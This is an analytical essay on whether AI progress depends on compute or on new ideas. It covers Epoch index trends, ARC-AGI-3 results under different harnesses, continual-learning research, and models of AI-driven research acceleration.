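GPT-5.5 scored 2.2 points higher on Epoch's index than GPT-5.4, which had come out seven weeks earlier. At the usual rate, the gain over that period would have been 1.9 points. GPT-5.5 drew on two years of research and a new base model, yet its gain was only slightly above the trend. The research may still have been valuable, since the trend itself may depend on a regular supply of such work.

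According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra was OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, and the first in which other models played a significant part in supervising the training. In its announcement, OpenAI credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". It says in the system card that the alignment work ranged from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of answers in RL. OpenAI didn't disclose in the announcement how many operations or how much data the training used, or how it was split between pre-training and RL, so outsiders can't calculate what Astra would have scored with the previous method and the same chips.

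Gains can be hard to explain even for models with published designs. An updated V4-Flash from July 2026 scores 154.4 on Epoch's index, five points more than V4-Pro scored in April, although the original V4-Flash used only about a quarter of V4-Pro's pre-training compute. Something other than the size of the original pre-training run must explain much of the difference, but it could be more RL, better data, longer answers or a new technique.

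With inside access, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. This is stronger evidence than any public chart that compute doesn't explain everything. But it concerns the speed-up, and steady growth in compute could still account for much of the underlying progress. Anthropic also had much of the report redacted, so other researchers can't check the reasoning.

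### Limits on text, chips, power and money

Growth in inputs can't continue forever. Genewein and colleagues warn that good text may run short later this decade, and DeepSeek more than doubled its training text between V3 and V4-Pro. RL reduces the dependence on human text but needs problems to train on. Khatri and colleagues spent their extra compute on repeated passes through the same mathematics problems, and a lab that wants its models to have broader skills has to build new tasks.

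Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing fourfold a year. If both rates held and runs stayed equally long, the largest run's share of the world's capacity would grow by about a fifth each year. Memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

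Getting more power for AI depends on construction as well as supply. By January 2026, the world's AI facilities had a power capacity comparable to New York State's peak demand. In a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI looked for bottlenecks in compute, power and data up to 2030 and judged that each could probably be overcome.

Financing may become a limit sooner. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise capital or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace. Epoch also reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Axios cited a projection that OpenAI would burn $14 billion in 2026. Epoch nevertheless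 thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, judging by Anthropic's expansion.

### What a slowdown would reveal

A slowdown in compute growth would provide the variation that the past data lack. If growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year while everything else continued as before, the simple formula would give these predictions for Epoch's index.

| Source of the present 14 points a year | Points a year after the slowdown |
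|---|---|
| All from compute | 7 |
| Half from compute, half from the rest | 10.5 |
| None from compute | 14 |

Epoch's 90% intervals for the best recent models extend about 3 points either way, so the first two rows would be hard to distinguish after a single year.

Slower growth in compute would probably change "the rest" too. It would hold back methods that gain their advantage from scale and leave researchers with fewer chips for experiments, though it might also push laboratories to search harder for new ideas.

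A shortage of power or memory chips, with money still plentiful, would come closest to a fair test of how much progress depends on more compute, because laboratories could keep their researchers while their training runs stopped growing. A funding shortage would cut salaries and experiments as well as data centres. A voluntary slowdown of the kind Amodei has called for would limit both the growth of compute and the development of new methods.

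If progress stayed fast while compute stayed flat, known principles could still be enough, since better data and many small improvements would produce the same result as a breakthrough. Outsiders would need published training details to tell whether the gains came from those improvements or from a new idea. If progress slowed sharply, Sutskever and LeCun could say that the present design had always depended on brute force, while Amodei could say that compute had always been the main ingredient.

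## Whether engineering can make up for missing abilities

Critics of the present approach name three abilities that people have and models seem to lack: sample efficiency, continual learning and generalisation to unfamiliar tasks. Developers have found an engineering substitute for each. If the substitutes work well enough, developers may not need a new principle.

| Ability | People | Language models | What engineers supply |
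|---|---|---|---|
| Sample efficiency | Learn to drive in about 50 hours | Train on trillions of words, then on many repeated attempts at practice tasks | Enormous data sets and RL tasks that a program can check |
| Continual learning | Become more useful over months in a job | Keep the same weights after release | Long contexts, written notes, frequent retraining |
| Generalisation to unfamiliar tasks | Can work out a new game in minutes | Do well near their training, less predictably elsewhere | Broader training and a better harness |

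### Patel's objection and Amodei's replies

AI companies pay for practice tasks that teach a model to use particular programs, such as a web browser or Slack. In his February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Patel asked why this is necessary if models are close to learning on the job as people do, since such a model could work out an unfamiliar program by itself, as a new employee would. He also said that models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" when he uses them for work such as choosing clips from a transcript, but that he can't help them improve over the following months as he could a human editor.

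Amodei replied that the tasks are meant to produce generalisation, as broader text did between GPT-1 and GPT-2, and not to cover every program.

He agreed that models need far more data than people do, but questioned the comparison because a human brain starts with a structure shaped by evolution, while a model starts with random weights. He therefore placed training somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning. He placed a model's learning from its context somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

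Amodei also argued that learning within a long context may be enough, noting that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He said users of coding models rarely complain that the model hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel suggested that programming is a special case, because the codebase already records much of what the job requires. Amodei replied that this supports his point, since the model can take in a codebase through its context that a new engineer might need six months to understand. He wasn't sure that training and context would be enough, but he saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning itself within a year or two.

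The comparison with evolution is only an analogy for why inefficient training might not matter, and no measurement in the interview supports it. On generalisation and long contexts, Amodei relied on what Anthropic sees internally and gave no figures. Evidence since published by other researchers supports him more on generalisation than on long contexts.

### Practice in place of sample efficiency

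A person who read a million words a week for 50 years would read about 2.6 billion words. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, more than 10,000 times as many. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel puts the gap at a factor of a million. Any such number is rough, because people also learn from what they see and do.

A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, so inefficient training matters most where practice is hard to get. Patel calls the property that lets a model practice a task at scale "grindability". In programming, a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point, and training can pick out what worked. They can't do this on a real shopping site, which would block them, so developers build imitation websites by hand. Patel thinks this helps explain why computer use has improved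 more slowly than programming, even though a program can easily check whether an order went through. Still, Amodei recalled scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rising from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months.

Nobody can faithfully simulate a court case, an election or a new business. The results take months or years to arrive, and a developer can't rerun events to find out which decision mattered. A model therefore has to handle such work either by transferring ability from other tasks or by learning from very few attempts. This is the strongest part of Patel's argument, because spending more money doesn't give the model more attempts to learn from.

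Better training methods have helped a little. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 ICML paper, combines quick changes to the text in a model's context with slow changes to its weights. On reasoning tasks, this method needed as little as a third of the data that RL alone needed. That reduction is useful, but small compared with the gap between how much data models and people need to learn.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test on unfamiliar games

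A model that learns slowly in training may still learn quickly once it is in use. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks and competitions, built ARC-AGI-3 to measure learning in use. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, describes 135 simple games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a handful of actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so knowledge from books should help very little.

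The score depends on how many actions the player needs, since each action is a piece of experience. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model scores

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, because they combine what the player has learned earlier. Thinking is free, however much of it the model does between actions.

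The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The 100% figure therefore doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

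When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, a set of 55 that ARC Prize uses to test leading models. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same set, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both results come from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every company's model the same plain interface, so the rise must have come from Astra's training rather than a better harness.

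This is the best public support for Amodei's claim about generalisation, but a developer could invent thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, though the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark's name. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones by design, which makes such training harder but doesn't rule it out. If OpenAI did train Astra on many similar games, the score would show that broad practice carries over to new games of the same general kind, which is less than Amodei claims.

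### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's tools for managing context. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes in its visible replies. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. When the record grows too long, the adapter replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction.

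| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The adapter's best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

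The weights were the same in every run, and the adapter contains no information about the games. In the standard harness, then, Astra mainly lacked access to its own earlier thinking. It could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but it couldn't reliably choose what to write down for later. People don't have to write notes to remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer in this respect. ARC Prize still holds that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness. That stricter requirement tests something close to the selective memory that Demis Hassabis says is missing.

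The harness made an even larger difference to Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Bigio and Sanders found that the standard harness made Sol work out each game again after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping Sol's earlier reasoning and turning on compaction nearly tripled its score. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) went further and gave Sol files, a command line and the ability to write programs.

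| What surrounded GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| The same, with reasoning kept and compaction on | 38.3% |
| Rodionov's general agent, which he also used unchanged on other tests | 89.6% |
| Rodionov's agent with procedures specific to ARC-AGI-3 | 97.9% |

The last two rows aren't strictly comparable with the first two because Rodionov's agents also received images and a general description of how the games work, and had a looser limit on actions. He also couldn't separate the benefit of better organisation from that of extra computation. Even so, the 13.3% score was clearly a poor measure of what Sol's weights made possible.

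Some harnesses encode the designer's understanding of the task, and they can fail as soon as the task changes. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one public game, but in another the score was 0% with or without it. The foundation excludes such harnesses from its official results because scores obtained with them reflect the designer's intelligence as well as the model's.

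Rodionov tested a much smaller aid, a simple script that restarted a level after the agent lost. The description already included this instruction, and the script added no new information about the games. With the script, GPT-5.5's score at high effort rose from 34.9% to 45.9%, and Sol's at maximum effort rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. Evidently a model can fail to follow an instruction reliably even when it is in the model's context.

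We can't tell from these tests whether stronger models need less help of this kind. The game-specific procedures added 26 points to GPT-5.5's score at high effort and only 8 to Sol's at maximum effort, but Sol had just 10 points left to gain.

Useful engineering around a model can also be built into the model later. Chain-of-thought reasoning began as a prompting technique, and OpenAI later trained o1 to reason that way on its own. The foundation expects the best ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too.

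ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike running a business, playing the games involves fixed rules, a definite way to win, and immediate feedback on each action.

### Maps inside a network and maps in its notes

A model can also perform well without forming a sound picture of its subject, and then fail when something unexpected happens. Two studies of small, specialised transformers had very different results on this, and Transformer presents them as mixed evidence.

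In the 2022 Othello study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. They then altered that activity to represent a different board. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, which is good evidence that it used the internal board to choose moves. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the representation was simpler than it had first seemed. The network recorded whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white.

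The 2024 New York study, by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, was less encouraging. Because their transformers had formed a false map from taxi directions, closing about 1% of the streets cut one model's success at finding a valid route from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. Models trained on random routes instead of efficient ones formed better maps, which fits Amodei's view that varied experience matters. In a 2025 study, Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets. It predicted the paths well, but when they adapted it to predict forces, it didn't recover Newton's law of gravity.

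These small experiments can't tell us whether a system as large as Astra forms sound internal models.

Astra can also put its model of a game into words and code. According to ARC Prize, it wrote short notes on where objects were, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. When testers let it run programs, it wrote software for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict patrols and a third to compare its predictions with what happened. A written model can be corrected when a prediction fails, whereas the taxi network had no way to revise its map after a road closed. Written models are therefore a promising substitute for a reliable internal map, as long as mistakes show up quickly and clearly.

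### Notes and long contexts in place of learning on the job

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so anything it learns from one user has to stay in its context or in stored notes. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that stored notes and compaction serve the same purpose, since in both cases a model writes a summary for a later session to use. It predicts that both will keep improving as developers train models for them.

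The gains measured so far are modest. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested frozen models with two kinds of written memory, "experience" and "instruction", on 97 tasks.

| Mistral Large on 97 tasks | Average success | Solved in all four attempts | Earlier solutions retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 3.1% | – |
| Experience memory | 10.3% | 3.1% | 88% |
| Instruction memory | 17.0% | 3.1% | 65% |

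Instruction memory raised average success 2.6-fold, but it didn't increase the number of tasks that Mistral solved every time. Mistral also lost more of the solutions it had already found. When it used notes that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, had built up, its average success rose to 28.9%. So part of the difficulty is writing good notes, and stronger models may overcome it.

Experience within a single context doesn't always help either. Rodionov gave his general agent seven tutorial mazes before the one that counted.

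| Model and effort | Score without tutorials | Score after tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 50.9 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 63.3 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 60.4 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 69.4 | 68.0 |

GPT-5.5 did worse after seven practice mazes, and Sol showed no consistent change, although the practice more than doubled its costs. A person would probably have benefited from it. These results count against the idea that a model will learn a job as long as the relevant experience fits in its context.

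Much of a job won't fit in a model's context. At a million words a week, six months of reading is about 26 million words, and a job also involves conversations, images and mistakes. Amodei says nothing in principle prevents longer contexts, but he told Patel that a model may do worse at lengths it didn't train on. V4-Pro's retrieval already declines well before its limit of a million tokens. Patel takes Amodei's remark as a hint that skills from short tasks don't carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. More practically, he argues that a growing store of context is expensive, and that compressing experience into weights helps people generalise from it.

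Frequent retraining avoids the need for an ever longer context. The information company Thomson Reuters took freely available models and trained them further in stages. Its *Thomson technical report* compares the gains to those of several model generations, though this is the company's own assessment. But a team of engineers had to choose the data and run the training. That approach can keep a model up to date in a field such as law, but it won't teach the model one editor's preferences within days.

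### Putting new experience into the weights

An alternative is to keep training a model while people use it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so changing them to learn a new task can make it worse at an old one. Transformer contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and separately while the cortex changes slowly.

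*In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured how much a model forgets when it learns new facts by adding four sets of 500 facts, one after another. By the end, the model retained 31% of its recall of the first set. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3 models just 20 facts in sequence. The models were better at using a fact to answer new questions when they learned it from varied examples instead of repeated wording. When a later update stopped a model from using an earlier fact, the probabilities the model gave to possible answers sometimes still showed a trace of that fact. Some forgetting may therefore be a failure to retrieve information the model still has, which could be easier to repair than a loss of the information itself.

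Making models larger may not solve the problem. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system that learns from use by replaying earlier experiences, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia and his colleagues studied a different problem, plasticity loss, in which long training makes a network slower to adapt to anything new. They concluded that even large transformers will eventually suffer from it, and it appeared even when the mix of training data stayed constant.

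Several methods reduce forgetting. Fast-slow training kept models closer to their starting point than reinforcement learning alone did, so they forgot less and learned the next task more easily. Google's Nested Learning updates different parts of a network at different speeds. Its prototype, Hope, did better than a standard transformer on language and reasoning tests, according to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM AI architect quoted in the article, said the results don't resolve forgetting.

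Nobody has published a demonstration of continual learning over a realistic length of time. *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026), a paper on a small model that updates every night from its user's feedback, notes that the methods it builds on had been tested for one round of improvement, not over weeks. Its researchers found no long-running results to compare with their own. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Laboratories may have unpublished results, but the public research so far doesn't support his prediction.

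Developers also have good reasons to keep weights frozen even if they find a working method for updating them. As Byrnes pointed out, tests before release are less informative if the model keeps learning from users. That learning could also gradually erase the model's refusal to help with harmful requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that the weights that store skills also store safety training. A written memory is easier to inspect and delete than a change to the weights, so it may be the better choice for some jobs even if the model learns less from it.

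### How to tell a substitute from the ability

To separate the two, researchers would need a subject that no model has encountered and for which nobody has built practice tasks. They could invent a formal system with 20 layers of concepts, each defined in terms of the layers below. This would be a real version of Steven Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra. People and models would get the same lessons and feedback over several weeks, and the course would be several times longer than the model's context window. The researchers would finalize the harness and the compute budget before anyone saw the subject.

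After each layer, everyone would attempt new problems, and the researchers would record accuracy and effort per problem. They would test a frozen model with its own notes and, if one existed, a model that updated its weights. A third version would get the same compute but no notes from earlier lessons, to measure how much of any gain came from the extra compute alone. The model that updated its weights would also repeat its old programming and safety tests, to check whether learning the new subject had worsened its results.

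A person who has learned the first 14 layers can solve a problem in the 15th without working through them again. If the frozen model had to reconstruct the earlier concepts from its notes each time, its effort should rise with every layer, or its accuracy should fall. If it instead kept pace with people through all 20 layers, its notes would be a working substitute for this kind of learning, and Patel's objection would be much weaker. If it kept pace only while the lessons fitted in its context, engineers would have given it an excellent short-term memory but not continual learning.

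## What more researchers, human or AI, can add

Broader training, better harnesses and written memories all take research to develop. A laboratory can hire more people to do it or, increasingly, run AI agents. But progress doesn't always speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, and in many industries each researcher has contributed less as the field matured.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues divided the rate of progress in several fields by the amount of research going into them. In their best-known example, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014. By the end, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had fallen by about 7% a year.

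Chip density kept growing exponentially for four decades only because the industry kept adding research effort as the problems got harder. AI laboratories have been adding effort much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a laboratory's staff grows 18-fold in three or four years, and no company can hire that fast for long. If research effort is to keep growing at this pace, AI systems will have to supply most of it.

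### Researchers need chips for their experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so a laboratory that hires ten times as many people without buying more chips may leave many of them waiting for compute. Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function:

Y = [½K^r + ½L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour. All three start at 1. The exponent r sets how well labour can replace compute. If r = −1, the two are complements, so adding more of one helps little without more of the other. If r = ½, they are substitutes, and extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of compute, for example by designing smaller experiments or choosing better ones.

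Suppose K stays at 1 and L rises to 10. With r = −1, output is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. With r = ½, it is (0.5 + 1.58)², or about 4.3.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Output if complements (r = −1) | Output if substitutes (r = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | Just under 2 | 266 |

Doubling the staff gives nearly the same result in both cases, so ordinary hiring is little help in estimating r. A thousandfold increase, which is conceivable only with AI agents, would either little more than double the laboratory's output or raise it far more, depending on r.

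In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closer to reality, using data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on changes in relative prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that can substitute compute for researchers should buy much more compute per researcher, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should not. They express the result as an elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which is 2 for r = ½ and ½ for r = −1.

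Their two ways of measuring K gave opposite answers. When they counted all the compute used for research, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was about 2.6, which makes them good substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its leading models, it was about zero, which makes them strict complements. The results differ because leading models kept growing. Chip-hours became cheaper, but each near-full-size experiment used many more of them, and laboratories did not replace such experiments with people.

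Which measure is better probably depends on the research. An engineer can fix a bug in the training software with a few small runs, but small runs are a poor test of methods whose benefits grow with scale. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare the results. A much cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

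### What laboratories spend on experiments

Laboratories seem to think experiments are very valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model. Other researchers have estimated similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models.

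Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, gives newer but less detailed figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists these figures alongside its own estimates.

| Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
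| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last row rose almost fivefold in a year and now makes up about two-thirds of the total. Anthropic doesn't separate experiments from final training runs, so we can't check whether its ratio of the two resembles OpenAI's. The row also includes Claude's work inside the company, so some of this "compute" is research labour.

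In economic theory, these budgets also show how much each input is worth. A company that minimizes its costs will spend on each input in proportion to how much a small percentage increase in it adds to output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that about a third of the cost of developing a model went to researchers' salaries. By this rule, 10% more researchers would raise output by roughly 3%, and 10% more of everything else would raise it by roughly 7%. The rule covers only small changes, and it assumes that a company can buy as much of each input as it wants. Anthropic could not, since it describes itself as consistently short of compute, according to Tom's Hardware.

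### How much research AI systems do

Anthropic publishes the most detailed measure of AI research labour, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which Mint explains in *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. At level AL3, AI collaborates with people on a task, and at AL4 it leads the task from start to finish under human supervision. In August 2026, over 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at one of these two levels. Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at any one time.

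These percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic's own models made the ratings. They also don't measure how valuable the work was. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks while people made nearly all the decisions that determined whether the next model was better. And Anthropic has a commercial interest in fast automation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the core of the business plan in the prospectus is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI.

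OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents eventually completed. OpenAI, like Anthropic, relies on its own measurements.

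Measures of activity have grown much faster than measures of results. The first and third figures below come from an essay by Ramez Naam, which he summarises in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026). The figure for code appears in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Tokens used per researcher at OpenAI | 124× |
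| Code per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to the third quarter of 2026 | 45× |
| Experiments per researcher at OpenAI | 1.6× |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, as METR estimated it | About 2× |

The amount of code is a poor measure of research, because a programmer can solve the same problem in many lines or few. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of about 8× for merged code up to the second quarter of 2026, so the definition may matter a lot. The number of experiments is also an imperfect measure, because each experiment could have become larger or better designed.

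Still, we would expect a gap like this if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments, waiting for chips and interpreting results. If coding becomes 45 times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the project takes 1/2 + 1/90, or about 51%, of its original time, so research goes 1.96 times as fast. Nobody has measured the real split, so the closeness to METR's estimate is a coincidence.

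A doubling is still a large effect. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### Trials on open-ended and well-specified problems

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents can do without much help. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering on both questions, but the researchers who had written the papers judged the results and rejected both. When Kirgis and colleagues tried GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, the outcome was similar.

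Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The judges had also spent a long time on their own answers and might have undervalued a different approach. But the agents could carry out a project without producing research that experts in the subject would accept, so the study separates two abilities that Anthropic's index combines. METR's unsuccessful attempt to have models design evaluations also suggests that these abilities are distinct.

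Agents do better when someone has already specified the problem and the measure of success. Anthropic's trials of automated alignment researchers, published in August 2026, gave much more favourable results on such problems. Cunningham and colleagues find a similar split in the companies' system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Models usually outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but they often fail at complex debugging.

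AI may be able to come up with research ideas as well as do engineering. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, and another that found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution. A high rating shows only that an idea looks promising before it is tested. In machine learning, many such ideas fail when someone tries them, which is one reason laboratories spend so much on experiments.

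### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Better AI can do more research, which leads to better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues show that no such explosion occurs if the difficulty of finding new improvements rises fast enough, even when AI does all the research.

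They look for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. This happens if

(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research) × (effect of better methods on AI ability) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. They set the first, the return to research, at 1 because the efficiency of training methods and total research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They set the third at 6.5, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which means that tripling the efficiency of methods adds about 7 points. The product therefore exceeds 1 if the middle term is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

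Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' own reports that each index point has added around 9% to productivity since coding agents appeared. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives 0.585, so in this model one extra index point eventually leads to another 0.585 of a point, which leads to another 0.34, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.585), or about 2.4 points. AI's contribution more than doubles the original gain, but each round is smaller than the one before. If each point added 15% instead, the rounds would stay about the same size.

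The conclusion depends heavily on how fast methods improve. The table shows the threshold at several yearly rates of improvement that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly gain in the efficiency of methods | Extra research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5× | 18% |
| 3× | 15% |
| 3.5× | 13% |
| 10× | 7% |

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the estimated 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. However, that rate fits poorly with the other numbers in the model. It would add 15 index points a year, and a fourfold increase in training compute would add another 9, for a total of 24. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year. A threefold efficiency gain would bring the total to 16, which is much closer.

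The 9% figure is also weak because it comes from self-reports, and engineers may misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In a METR survey, technical workers put the gain at 1.4- to 2-fold, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They also lack data on how much laboratories spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort brings a smaller return.

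METR's finding doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because Anthropic was adding staff and chips during the period, and a self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without those additions. Mowshowitz notes that a simple extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, with no observed bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. This should worry anyone who assumed such bottlenecks would appear early. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, and a trend over one year can easily change.

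A feedback loop could also be strong in only some parts of research. Suppose that training a model takes two processes and that their compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two, then overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both start at 1, A is 0.5. When AI makes the second process 10 times as efficient, A rises to 0.91, about 1.8 times as high. However efficient the second process becomes, A can't double unless the first improves too. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", rapid progress that ends once most of the remaining work is in the part that hasn't improved. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs. If they are right, AI could speed up engineering a great deal before it does much to help find new principles.

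They also separate the narrow abilities useful for AI research from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. AI could become much better at improving training code without improving much at, say, running a business. A laboratory's research could then speed up while people outside hardly noticed.

### Naam's doubts about feedback loops and agent swarms

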